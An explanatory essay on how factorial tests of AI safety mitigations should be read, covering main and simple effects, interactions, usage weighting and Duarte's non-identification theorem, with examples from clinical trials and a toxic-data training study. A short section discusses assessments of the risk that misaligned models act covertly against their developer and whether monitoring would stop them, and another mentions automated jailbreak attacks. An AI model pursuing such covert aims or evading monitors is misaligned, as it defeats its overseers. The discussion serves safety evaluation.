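# Estimating the effect of one AI safety mitigation from factorial tests of several

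## Factorial tests of safety mitigations and how they are read

A factorial test measures several interventions at once by switching each on and off in every combination. AI developers can run such tests on safety mitigations, which are measures meant to make a system's behaviour safer. Suppose a developer finds that a full set of mitigations sharply reduces harmful answers, and now wants to know what one of them does, perhaps because it costs money or makes the model refuse harmless requests. The answer depends on which combinations the developer ran and how it averages the results.

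Developers rarely rely on a single mitigation. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the dangers of large language models and the remedies for them, describes using several layers as best practice. Some layers act during training. Data filtering removes harmful text from the training data, and refusal training shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with the refusals it should give. Other layers act while the model is in use. A system prompt is text placed before the user's first message. The operator, the business or developer that builds a product on the model, usually writes it and may include safety instructions. An input filter screens requests before they reach the model, and an output filter screens answers before they reach the user.

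Safety mitigations often act on the same request in turn, so an earlier one can leave few harmful requests for a later one to stop. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an input filter named Jev blocked 517 of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark, so only three reached the model. With the filter on, better refusal training could have prevented at most three harmful answers, no matter how many it would have prevented with the filter off.

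### A test with two mitigations

In the example below, a developer tests two mitigations, an output filter (A) and a safety system prompt (B), and wants to know the effect of A, the focal mitigation. A=1 when the developer applies the filter and A=0 when not, and likewise for B. The two settings of each mitigation give four combinations, or cells. The tester assigns conversations to the cells at random and records the share in each cell that contain a harmful answer. The conversation is the unit because it receives the mitigations and the tester measures the outcome on it. The rates below are invented.

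| | No output filter (A=0) | Output filter (A=1) | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt (B=0) | 20% | 8% | −12 points |
| Safety prompt (B=1) | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
| Effect of the prompt | −14 points | −4 points | |

Each figure in the margins is a simple effect, the effect of one mitigation with the others fixed at a stated combination of settings. The filter has two simple effects: −12 percentage points without the safety prompt and −2 with it.

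The standard way of summarising such a table comes from Frank Yates, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, wrote (1) for the result with neither treatment, a and b for the results with one treatment alone, and ab for the result with both. The main effect of A is the average of its two simple effects:

½[(ab − b) + (a − (1))] = ½[(4 − 6) + (8 − 20)] = −7 points

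The interaction is half the difference between them:

½[(ab − b) − (a − (1))] = ½[(4 − 6) − (8 − 20)] = +5 points

Yates included the factor of one half in the interaction for convenience. It gives the interaction the same precision as the main effects and allows the simple effects to be recovered by addition and subtraction. The filter's effect is −7 + 5 = −2 points with the prompt and −7 − 5 = −12 points without it. Other statisticians omit the half. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, define the interaction as the full difference between the simple effects, which is +10 points in this table. They also let the main effect be any weighted average of the simple effects, whereas the usual definition weights them equally.

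Whether two mitigations interact also depends on the scale of measurement. If the filter had removed 60% of the harmful answers in both rows, the second row would have fallen from 6% to 2.4%. The filter's two effects would then be equal as proportions but unequal in points (−12 and −3.6). Yates warned that the additive rule behind these formulas is "provisionally imposed by the statistician" and is not a property of the data. The rule cannot hold for mitigations as strong as these. The filter alone removes 12 points and the prompt alone removes 14, so together they would have to remove 26 points from a starting rate of 20%.

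A small main effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a two-by-two test on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model, in which the system prompt and the user's prompt each had either a neutral or a security-minded wording. The outcome was recall, the share of the cases a model should catch that it does catch. The main effect of the user's wording was only +0.9 points. Under the neutral system prompt, the security-minded user wording raised recall by 14.6 points (from 52.8% to 67.4%), but under the security-minded system prompt it lowered recall by 12.8 points (from 98.5% to 85.7%). The paper puts the system prompt's main effect at about 36 times the user prompt's. That ratio is so large because the user prompt's two effects nearly cancel. When both prompts were neutral to begin with, making only the system prompt security-minded raised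 recall by 45.7 points, about three times the gain from changing only the user's prompt.

### Potential outcomes and identification

Statisticians define these comparisons precisely using potential outcomes. The potential outcome Y_ab is the outcome a conversation would have if the tester set A to a and B to b. Each conversation has four potential outcomes, and the filter's simple effect without the safety prompt is the average of Y_10 − Y_00. Random assignment makes each cell's mean an unbiased estimate of the average Y_ab for that cell. Testers of language models can often send the same request through every cell instead of assigning it to only one. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes such a test, which held the user's query fixed while crossing eight families of system prompt with three levels of clarity and three variants of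 each.

Duarte (2024), in *Extrapolating Single-Treatment Effects Out of Factorial Experiments*, also uses a potential outcome with one subscript, Y_a. This is the outcome a unit would have if the tester set only A and left B at its natural value, the value B takes when the tester does not set it. For a safety prompt, the natural value is whatever the operator chose to write or leave out. A factorial test sets B in every cell, and Duarte proves that the test's results do not in general determine the average of Y_a.

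To "fix" a quantity here means to identify it. A quantity is identified if the available kinds of data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it given an unlimited sample. Sampling error is a separate problem, and more data reduces it. If the 20% in the table came from 400 conversations, its standard error would be 2 percentage points, and with 40,000 conversations it would be 0.2 points. But if the tester had never run the cell with the filter alone, they could not learn the 8% from any number of conversations in the other three cells without assuming something about how the two mitigations combine.

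### Why experimenters cross their factors

Factorial tests were developed in farming research, where Yates's colleague Ronald Fisher was their chief advocate. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher argued against the maxim that an experimenter should ask only one question at a time. He relied more on argument than on results. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*, remarks that Fisher could not then have pointed to a single experiment successfully carried out on these principles.

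Fisher's first reason for using factorial designs was precision. In a test of a filter and a prompt with 400 conversations in each of the four cells, the filter's main effect compares the 800 conversations that had the filter with the 800 that did not. The prompt's main effect uses the same 1,600 conversations, comparing the 800 that had the prompt with the 800 that did not. Two separate experiments with the same precision would need 3,200 conversations in total. The saving applies only to main effects, since a simple effect compares 400 conversations with 400 and has a standard error about 1.4 times as large.

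The second reason was that experiments on one factor at a time give no information about interactions. The third, which Fisher thought the most important, was that a conclusion has a wider basis if the experimenter has varied the surrounding conditions. A filter that works under several system prompts is more likely to work under a new one than a filter tested under a single prompt. But the conditions tested may not resemble the conditions of use. In the invented test, the tester gave half of the conversations a safety prompt, while operators may write them far more or far less often. As Duarte points out, even someone who knew all the interactions would still have to decide how to combine the effects for the setting in which people will use the system.

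### Two schools of factorial trial

Medical researchers later adopted the design, many of them for a different purpose. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces two schools of thought. One goes back to Richard Peto, who argued in 1978 that a two-by-two trial can give "two independent answers for the price of one". Researchers in this school want the effect of each drug by itself. They include a group that receives both drugs so that they need fewer patients, and they assume that the drugs do not interact. If so, a drug's two simple effects are equal, and every patient in the trial helps to estimate that single effect.

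The standard example is ISIS-2, a heart-attack trial of 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals, reported in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988). Each patient received either streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, or a placebo infusion, and either aspirin or placebo tablets. The paper gives total deaths for each drug and deaths among patients allocated both or neither. Subtraction gives the deaths among those allocated only streptokinase or only aspirin.

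| Treatment | Vascular deaths within five weeks | Second heart attack in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 568 of 4,300 (13.2%) | 2.9% |
| Streptokinase only | 448 of 4,300 (10.4%) | 3.8% |
| Aspirin only | 461 of 4,295 (10.7%) | 1.9% |
| Both | 343 of 4,292 (8.0%) | 1.8% |

The assumption held almost perfectly for deaths. Streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.79 percentage points without aspirin and by 2.74 points with it. The assumption did not hold for second heart attacks, which were 0.9 points more common with streptokinase among patients who had no aspirin but no more common among those who had it. So two treatments can act additively on one outcome and interact on another, even within one trial. A developer who finds that two mitigations act additively on harmful answers still has to check whether they do so on refusals of harmless requests.

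Researchers in the other school, which descends from Fisher and Yates, run factorial trials whether or not they expect interactions. They usually aim to build or improve a treatment with several parts, and they want to know the main effects and the interactions for their own sake. Walwyn and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of a trial that sent text messages to people trying to stop smoking. Among those who received neither of two kinds of message, 41% had stopped a month later. The rate was 43% among those who received each kind alone and 31% among those who received both. The main effect of each kind is about −5 points, which poorly describes its effect when sent alone, since neither kind did harm by itself.

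The two schools can randomise the same patients to the same four groups, but, as Walwyn and colleagues stress, they want to estimate different quantities. Researchers need to assume no interaction when they want the effect of a drug given alone but estimate it from all the patients. The dispute goes back to at least 1935, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that experimenters want simple effects, and that factorial experiments of ordinary size measure these badly and can miss interactions large enough to mislead. Yates replied that only a factorial experiment can reveal an interaction.

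Peto's assumption is a poor fit for mitigations that act in turn on the same requests, so a tester has reason to measure the interaction. But Neyman's worry about size still applies. In the invented test, with 400 conversations in each cell, the whole difference between the filter's simple effects would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The tester would notice a difference of 10 points but could easily miss one of 3, so a statistical test that finds no interaction is weak evidence that there is none.

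### Adding one at a time and removing one at a time

A full factorial test of k mitigations has 2^k cells, or 8 for three mitigations and 32 for five. Cells are easy to run when the mitigations are prompts and filters, but with data filtering and refusal training, each new combination requires its own training run. Papers on AI safety therefore often report a smaller test. In an add-one test, the developer starts with no mitigations and adds them one after another. In a remove-one test, the developer starts with the full set and takes out each mitigation in turn. With three mitigations, each of these tests fills four of the eight cells.

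| Mitigations applied | Full factorial | Add-one (A, then B, then C) | Remove-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | run | run | empty |
| A | run | run | empty |
| B | run | empty | empty |
| C | run | empty | empty |
| A and B | run | run | run |
| A and C | run | empty | run |
| B and C | run | empty | run |
| A, B and C | run | run | run |

Each comparison in an add-one or remove-one test is a simple effect at one combination of settings, and in an add-one test that combination depends on the order in which the mitigations are added. With the invented rates, a developer who adds the output filter first credits it with 12 points, and one who adds it after the safety prompt credits it with 2. A remove-one test makes both mitigations look weak, because harmful answers rise from 4% to only 6% without the filter and 8% without the prompt, although the two together removed 16 points. These small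 increases are useful to a developer who is thinking of dropping one mitigation from a finished system, but they are a poor guide to what either mitigation would do by itself.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports an add-one test of four changes to a model's training data. The outcome was the share of attacks that succeeded after further, harmless training on mathematics problems. Attacks succeeded more often when the model was trained on only the safest text than when it was trained on all of it, which the paper suggests was probably because the model had seen no unsafe patterns. Adding rephrased versions of the unsafe text lowered the success rate. Adding examples of refusals then lowered it by 8.5 points to 25.1%, and lessons in moral reasoning lowered it further. The four changes can be combined in sixteen ways, and this sequence covers five. The 8.5 points are the effect of refusal examples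 on a model that already had filtered and rephrased data but not the moral lessons. The test doesn't show what the same examples would do for a model trained on unfiltered text, because it didn't include that combination.

Agricultural researchers had used the same shortcuts. Yates lists fertiliser trials that compared no fertiliser with nitrogen alone, nitrogen and phosphate, and nitrogen, phosphate and potash. Others compared no fertiliser with each pair of the three and with all three together. Yates notes that the choice depended largely on the experimenter's theory of how fertilisers work. Yates's data on peas show how such a choice could mislead. Nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds on ground without potash and by 19.6 pounds on ground with it. The interaction could have been chance, but if it was real, an experimenter who tried nitrogen only on ground with potash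 would have dismissed its effect as trivial.

A fractional factorial test is a more careful way to use fewer combinations. It leaves cells empty according to a balanced plan, so the main effects can still be estimated as long as certain complicated interactions are negligible. Walwyn and colleagues describe one that tested six changes to the feedback that hospital staff receive, using 32 of the 64 combinations. As a result, some interactions among three changes could not be distinguished from others, and a larger sample would not have separated them.

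## What "the effect of one mitigation" can mean

At least five quantities could be called the effect of the focal mitigation. They can differ in size and even in sign, and they suit different decisions.

### Five quantities

As before, A is the focal mitigation and B is another. E[ ] is the average over all units, and p is the share of units that have B in ordinary use.

| Quantity | Formula | Decision it suits |
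|---|---|---|
| Effect with the other off | E[Y_10 − Y_00] | Whether to adopt A as the first safeguard |
| Effect with the other on | E[Y_11 − Y_01] | Whether to remove A from a full set |
| Main effect | ½E[Y_10 − Y_00] + ½E[Y_11 − Y_01] | Which mitigations deserve further study |
| Usage-weighted effect | (1 − p)E[Y_10 − Y_00] + pE[Y_11 − Y_01] | Whether to include A in a rollout that gives B to a random share p of units |
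| Single-intervention effect | E[Y_1] − E[Y_0] | Whether to change A in a live system |

The top two rows are the simple effects. Removing A from a full set gives the effect of A with the other mitigation on, but with the opposite sign. If there are several other mitigations, "off" and "on" mean all of them off and all of them on. A also has a simple effect for each combination in between.

The main effect is a convenient summary for a tester screening many mitigations at once. The tester can use it to answer a practical question only if the two simple effects are about equal or B is present in about half of use.

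Zhao and Ding give an example in which other weights make more sense. An experiment is the pilot for a large programme, and the organisers intend to give B to one third of the population. Two thirds of people will then experience A without B, so the organisers should give the effect of A without B a weight of 2/3 and the effect with B a weight of 1/3. The choice of weights matters only if the mitigations interact. Changing the weights changes the answer by the change in the weight on the effect with B, multiplied by the interaction (the full difference between the simple effects).

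Analysts can choose among these quantities without noticing. Many regress the outcome on A, B and their product, and report the coefficient of A. Zhao and Ding show that the meaning of this coefficient depends on how the analyst codes B. If both factors are coded 0 or 1, it is the effect of A with B off. If both are coded −1 or +1, twice the coefficient is the main effect. If the analyst keeps the 0/1 coding but subtracts p from B before multiplying, the coefficient is the usage-weighted effect. Two analysts can therefore fit equivalent regressions to the same data and correctly report different effects of A.

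In the single-intervention effect, B takes its natural value. For a developer who controls every mitigation and applies B to every unit, that value is always 1, so the single-intervention effect is the same as the effect with B on. The two effects can differ when operators decide whether to apply B.

### A case in which the sign changes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether keeping toxic text out of the training data still helps once other mitigations are in place. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

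The researchers then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two benchmarks. One was Toxigen, a collection of harmless and toxic statements, the toxic ones aimed at 13 demographic groups. An automated rating service scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. In some runs, the researchers put a safety prompt first, asking the model to be respectful and unbiased.

Here the focal mitigation is clean data: A=1 for the model without 4chan text and A=0 for the model with 10%. The other mitigation is the safety prompt. These are the average Toxigen scores:

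| | 10% toxic data (A=0) | Clean data (A=1) | Effect of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt (B=0) | 49.50 | 41.40 | −8.10 |
| Safety prompt (B=1) | 29.07 | 32.12 | +3.05 |

Clean data lowered toxicity by 8.10 points without the prompt but raised it by 3.05 points when the prompt was used. A developer choosing a first safeguard would therefore keep the 4chan text out, while one who already used the prompt and cared only about this score would do better to include some. The main effect is the average of the two effects, −2.53 points, which suggests that clean data helps a little, although that isn't what happened in either case.

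If p is the share of use that carries the prompt, the usage-weighted effect of clean data is −8.10 + 11.15p points. That is −5.3 points at p = 0.25 and +1.9 at p = 0.9, and clean data looks harmful once p exceeds about 73%. The other benchmark, Real Toxicity Prompts, consists of unfinished passages designed to draw toxic completions from an older model. On that benchmark, clean data lowered the score by 14.93 points without the prompt and raised it by 6.16 with it, so the effect changes sign at about 71%.

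Li and colleagues also paired the two kinds of data with other ways of making a model less toxic. In supervised finetuning, the developer trains the model further on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text, without changing its weights.

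| Other mitigation | 10% toxic data | Clean data | Effect of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.50 | 41.40 | −8.10 |
| Supervised finetuning | 37.62 | 39.27 | +1.65 |
| Safety prompt | 29.07 | 32.12 | +3.05 |
| DPO | 27.45 | 38.86 | +11.41 |
| Weak steering | 16.25 | 36.30 | +20.05 |
| Medium steering | 8.19 | 28.31 | +20.12 |
| Strong steering | 2.63 | 19.82 | +17.19 |

Clean data was the worse choice alongside each of these mitigations. Its main effect depends on which mitigation the tester crosses it with: −2.53 points with the safety prompt, +1.66 with DPO and +4.55 with strong steering. Because the rest of the test can change the sign, a report of "the main effect of data filtering" is incomplete without naming it.

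Li and colleagues' explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A network with more concepts to represent than dimensions must let some of them share directions in its activations. If a concept is rare in the training data, its direction tends to overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so pushing the model away from it disturbs them too. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, adding examples of the rare patterns reduced their overlap with the others. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers that read the activations recognised toxic text more accurately when the training data included 4chan. On this account, 4chan text makes a model more toxic by default but also makes toxicity easier for later mitigations to target. The account fits steering best, since steering acts on these directions. The evidence that prompts and DPO work the same way is less direct.

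### How far the example can be trusted

The researchers trained small models on only 20 to 26 billion tokens (pieces of words), far fewer than developers use for today's chat models. Li and colleagues claim to definitively answer whether developers should filter toxic data, but an experiment of this size can't support a definitive answer. They do advise practitioners to find the best proportion of toxic data for their own models by experiment.

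The comparison also differs somewhat from the one a developer makes when filtering. Li and colleagues added toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text, so their 10% model was trained on more text overall, whereas a developer who filters a web crawl ends up with less. The text a developer removes is also likely to be milder and more varied than 4chan posts.

Two training runs per mixture are few. Rating 3,000 continuations gives a fairly precise average for one trained model, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary if the researchers trained the model again. The 3-point gap with the safety prompt could partly reflect that variation, though the second benchmark shows a larger gap in the same direction. Li and colleagues also chose the 10% mixture because steering worked best on it, which favours toxic data in the steering rows. That choice can't explain the DPO result, because all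 four mixtures from 5% to 20% toxic data scored lower than clean data (26.88 to 33.91, compared with 38.86). All four also scored lower with supervised finetuning, by smaller margins.

Steering lowered toxicity but also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, as measured by a loss that is lower for better models. Strong steering raised the loss from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean-data model and from 2.62 to 3.23 for the 10% model, so the 10% model had lost much of its general ability when it reached its toxicity score of 2.63. Weak steering raised the loss only slightly, to 2.63 and 2.65, and the models already differed by 20 points in toxicity at that strength.

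An experiment with deliberate attacks showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Li and colleagues used an automated method to search for text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean-data model and 82% on the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. If we treat the two sets of attacks as independent samples, the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain it.

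Finally, each row of the table has at most one other mitigation, but commercial chatbots usually combine finetuning, preference training and a system prompt. Before changing the data behind such a system, a developer would need to know the effect of clean data when all three are also in use. Li and colleagues do not report this effect in any cell.

### Why usage weights are not enough

Suppose a company offers the 10% model to operators and is considering replacing it with the clean-data model. It knows from production data what share of conversations carry a safety prompt, so it can calculate the usage-weighted effect. That effect may still differ from the single-intervention effect, for two reasons.

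The conversations that carry a safety prompt may differ from those that do not. If changing A leaves B as it was, the single-intervention effect is

E[Y_1 − Y_0] = (1 − p)E[Y_10 − Y_00 | B=0] + pE[Y_11 − Y_01 | B=1]

where the vertical bar means "among units whose natural value of B is". The usage-weighted effect has the same weights but replaces both terms with averages over all units. Suppose that the data make a difference only in the half of conversations that open with toxic text. To match the averages in the Toxigen table, the effects in that half must be −16.20 without the prompt and +6.10 with it. Now suppose that operators write safety prompts for exactly those conversations, because they know their users. The usage-weighted effect is −2.53 points. But every conversation that clean data can affect has the prompt, so the single-intervention effect is half of +6.10, or +3.05.

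The second reason is that operators may react to the change. Suppose that they put a safety prompt on 90% of conversations with the 10% model because they see how toxic it is without one. After the switch they see less toxicity, and the share drops to 50%. For simplicity, let the prompts fall on conversations at random. Average toxicity before and after is then:

E[Y_0] = 0.1 × 49.50 + 0.9 × 29.07 = 31.11

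E[Y_1] = 0.5 × 41.40 + 0.5 × 32.12 = 36.76

The switch raises toxicity by 5.65 points, more than either simple effect (−8.10 and +3.05). No choice of usage weights could produce this result, because any weighted average of the two simple effects lies between them.

Researchers who study how causes work through intermediate steps have names for the parts of this sum. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) distinguishes the total effect of a treatment from its controlled direct effect, which is the effect when the experimenter also fixes the intermediate variable. Each value at which the experimenter could fix that variable has its own controlled direct effect, just as each setting of B has its own simple effect. The paper also defines a pure direct effect, in which the intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had without the treatment.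 In the invented case, changing the data while 90% of conversations keep their prompts has a pure direct effect of +1.94 points. The remaining 3.71 points come from operators dropping the prompt.

Robins and colleagues use an imaginary pair of studies to show how both reasons can apply at once. Researchers want to know how much a clinic helps people who may take ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that can itself damage sight in some patients. The clinic treats that side effect. It has one benefit if everyone takes the drug, another if no one does, and a third if people choose for themselves. The third is not simply a weighted average of the other two. People who choose to take the drug are also more likely to accept treatment at the clinic, so the clinic helps them more than it helps an average person whom researchers have assigned to the drug. If people know that the clinic is there,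 this may also change who takes the drug.

### The same choice in drug trials

Drug regulators have had to settle a similar ambiguity. Patients in a trial often take rescue medication, an extra drug for when the assigned treatment does not do enough. Suppose a trial compares a new painkiller with a placebo. Patients on the placebo will probably take more rescue medication, which will reduce their pain too, so the painkiller will look less effective than it would if no one could take rescue medication. Comparing the two groups with or without rescue medication is legitimate, but if a report gives only "the effect of the painkiller", readers can't tell which comparison it refers to.

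ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) is the agreed international text on this. ICH is a council through which drug regulators and manufacturers harmonise their technical requirements, and an estimand is a precise description of the effect that a trial sets out to estimate. Under a treatment policy strategy, investigators use each patient's outcome whether or not the patient took additional (rescue) medication. Under a hypothetical strategy, they ask what the outcome would have been in a stated scenario, such as one in which rescue medication was unavailable. The treatment policy effect corresponds to the single-intervention effect, because B is left to take whatever value it would. The hypothetical effect without rescue medication corresponds to the effect with B off.

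ICH asks investigators to describe the scenario exactly. It warns that the words "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient does not need it. Similarly, when a developer reports what a filter does "without a safety prompt", the phrase could refer to all conversations in a world where operators can't write such prompts, or only to the conversations whose operators saw no need for one.

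Drug trials and factorial safety tests make different effects easy to estimate. In most drug trials, patients can take rescue medication when they need it, so investigators directly observe the outcomes for the treatment policy effect. To estimate the hypothetical effect, they have to infer what would have happened without rescue medication, using assumptions they often cannot check. In a factorial test, the tester fixes B, so they can estimate the hypothetical effects directly from the cells but need further assumptions to estimate the treatment policy effect. ICH recommends settling the question first and designing the trial to answer it, rather than choosing the question to fit the available data.

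It also recommends that investigators who report a treatment policy effect on symptoms add the proportion of patients in each group who used additional medication. A developer who changes a live model could likewise report the share of conversations with a safety prompt before and after the change. In the invented case above, readers would then see that toxicity rose because this share fell from 90% to 50%.

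### Crediting safeguards for low risk

The question also comes up when outsiders judge how safe an AI developer's models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. It made separate arguments about what the models can do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned (to pursue aims their developer did not intend), and whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent the harm. It concluded that the risk was low.

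METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk from older models was low and cited their limited capabilities.

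This judgement is about the separate contributions of several things that act together, and what it means in practice depends on which of the five quantities a reader has in mind. Limited capability is not a mitigation, but it can be treated as B. If a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, removing either the safeguards or the alignment training would hardly change the risk, so even good safeguards and good training have effects close to zero while the capability limit is in place. Without that limit, their effects could be large or small, and those are the effects that matter when deciding whether to release a much more capable model.

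No one has measured these effects in a factorial test. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Testers can switch monitoring off in a simulated task and count the harmful actions that follow, but they can't randomise real deployments to see which ones end in catastrophe. Capability also changes with each new model, whether or not the developer changes the safeguards. Even an exact estimate of what the safeguards contribute today would therefore need to be rechecked at every release.

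## Why factorial results do not fix the single-intervention effect

Weighting the cells by usage can give the wrong estimate when the operators who write safety prompts differ from those who don't. Better weights would not fix this, because a tester can measure every cell exactly and still not know what would happen if a developer changed only the mitigation being studied.

### Duarte's theorem

Duarte introduces the problem using the example of hospital patients with COVID-19. A is a drug, B is admission to intensive care, and Y is survival after two months. In a factorial experiment, researchers would assign both the drug and intensive care. In a trial of the drug alone, which measures the single-intervention effect, they would assign only the drug, and doctors would admit patients to intensive care as usual. Hospital records cover patients for whom researchers assigned neither. If doctors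 send the sickest patients to intensive care, severity affects both B and Y, and researchers may have no record of it.

Suppose that A and B each affect Y, that neither affects the other, and that unobserved causes influence both their natural values and Y. Duarte proves that researchers then cannot identify E[Y_a], the average outcome when they set only A, as in the trial of the drug alone, from factorial data, production data (here, the hospital records), or both combined. They cannot identify the effect, E[Y_1] − E[Y_0], from these data either.

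The theorem first appeared in May 2024 in *Identification of Single-Treatment Effects in Factorial Experiments* (Duarte, 2024), which called the assumptions needed to avoid its conclusion "heroic". The February 2026 revision keeps the theorem but calls the assumptions strong. One of them is that A and B do not interact in any unit.

The reason for the result lies in the formula given earlier for the single-intervention effect. Written for one setting of A, with a safety prompt as B, it is

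E[Y_a] = P(B=0) E[Y_a0 | B=0] + P(B=1) E[Y_a1 | B=1]

Production data supply the shares P(B=0) and P(B=1). The factorial test supplies E[Y_a0] and E[Y_a1], which are averages over all operators. The test's average without a prompt, for example, is

E[Y_a0] = P(B=0) E[Y_a0 | B=0] + P(B=1) E[Y_a0 | B=1]

The last term covers operators who normally write a prompt but whose prompt the tester has removed. This doesn't happen in ordinary use, but it affects the test result in proportion to the number of such operators. If operators who normally write a prompt and those who don't had the same outcomes under the same settings, the conditional averages would equal the overall ones and the extra term would cause no error. If B and Y have an unobserved common cause, these averages may differ.

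Anyone used to drug trials can easily overlook the problem. Explanation and elaboration documents for trial reports, such as *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, ask researchers to state whether they want the simple effect of A with B or without B. When patients can't get drug B outside the trial, its natural value is "off" for everyone, so the effect of A without B is also the single-intervention effect. But operators can write safety prompts outside a trial, so the natural value of a safety prompt may be "on" for some of them, and the two effects may then differ.

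### Two worlds that produce the same data

A small example shows that factorial data can fail to determine the effect of a single intervention. A developer is considering refusal training (A) for a model that does not yet have it. B is the operator's safety prompt. The unit is an operator's deployment, and the outcome is the share of its conversations that contain a harmful answer. Half of the operators normally omit the prompt (group N), and half normally add it (group P). The table gives invented harm rates for two possible worlds.

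| | Neither (Y_00) | Prompt only (Y_01) | Refusal training only (Y_10) | Both (Y_11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, group N | 40% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| World 1, group P | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| **World 1, average** | **50%** | **20%** | **40%** | **10%** |
| World 2, group N | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| World 2, group P | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| **World 2, average** | **50%** | **20%** | **40%** | **10%** |

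The tester assigns deployments to the four cells at random without recording which operators would have written a prompt, so the tester learns only the cell averages, which are the same in both worlds. Production data do not distinguish the worlds either. Refusal training is not in use in production, so in both worlds group N has a harm rate of 40% and group P, with its prompts, has a rate of 10%.

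Now suppose that the developer adds refusal training and every operator carries on as before. The harm rate beforehand is the one in production:

E[Y_0] = ½ × 40% + ½ × 10% = 25%

Afterwards, group N has refusal training only and group P has both mitigations:

World 1: E[Y_1] = ½ × 60% + ½ × 10% = 35%

World 2: E[Y_1] = ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%

Refusal training raises harm by 10 points in World 1 and lowers it by 10 points in World 2. Any method that uses only the test results and production data gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one. Collecting more conversations would only make the same figures more precise.

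In both worlds, the factorial results show that refusal training lowers the average from 50% to 40% without the prompt and from 20% to 10% with it, so any weighted average of the two simple effects gives an estimate of −10 percentage points. Splitting those effects by group shows the source of the error in World 1.

| Effect of refusal training | Group N | Group P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, without the prompt | +20 | −40 | −10 |
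| World 1, with the prompt | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| World 2, without the prompt | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| World 2, with the prompt | −20 | 0 | −10 |

In ordinary use, group N has no prompt and group P has one, so the relevant effects in World 1 are +20 and 0, which average +10. The test result is negative because it also includes the −40, the effect refusal training would have on group P if those operators stopped writing prompts.

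World 1 could arise if the two groups' users behave differently. Users of group N's products might respond to a refusal by rewording the request as fiction, and the model might then comply unless a safety prompt covers this tactic. Group P's users might ask for harmful things bluntly, and either mitigation would then stop most of their requests. World 2 could arise more simply, if the training examples cover the topics that come up in group N's products but not those in group P's.

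Combining the two kinds of data does reveal something. Production data give group N's harm rate with neither mitigation as 40%, and the test gives an average of 50%, so group P's rate must be 60%. The same subtraction gives group N's rate with the prompt only. All the figures without refusal training are then known. With refusal training there are four unknown rates and only two averages. Suppose that group P's rate with both mitigations is 10%, as it is in both worlds, and let x be group N's rate with refusal training only. The effect is then

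½x + ½ × 10% − 25% = ½x − 20%

Any x from 0% to 80% fits the test's average of 40%, because group P's rate could be whatever value produces that average. The effect is +10 points if x is 60%, zero if x is 40%, and −10 points if x is 20%.

The effect would remain undetermined even if some operators already used a version with refusal training. If we add such operators to both worlds, in equal numbers and with identical harm rates, the test results and production data still match, but the effects differ because of the other operators. Duarte's theorem covers this more general situation, in which both A and B vary in ordinary use. The formulas in the appendix to Duarte's paper do not reproduce the probabilities in its tables of counterexamples, but the theorem holds, and the two worlds above prove it without them.

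Duarte calls the error from this extrapolation F-bias. According to the 2024 version, any such attempt without substantial assumptions "will yield biased results". The revision uses "can" instead, which is more accurate because the factorial answer of −10 points is exactly right in World 2, although the developer cannot tell that from the data.

### Why an interaction test gives no warning

Statisticians usually check for an interaction before they rely on averages from a factorial test. Walwyn and colleagues quote Yates's advice that, without evidence of interaction, the averages are appropriate measures of the two factors. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands for factorial trials*, recommend evaluating the interaction to judge whether the usual analysis's assumptions are plausible. They are writing about trials that aim to evaluate two treatments separately, and the check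 makes sense for that purpose.

The running example passes the check. Both simple effects are −10 points in each world, so the average interaction is zero and even a very large sample would not show one.

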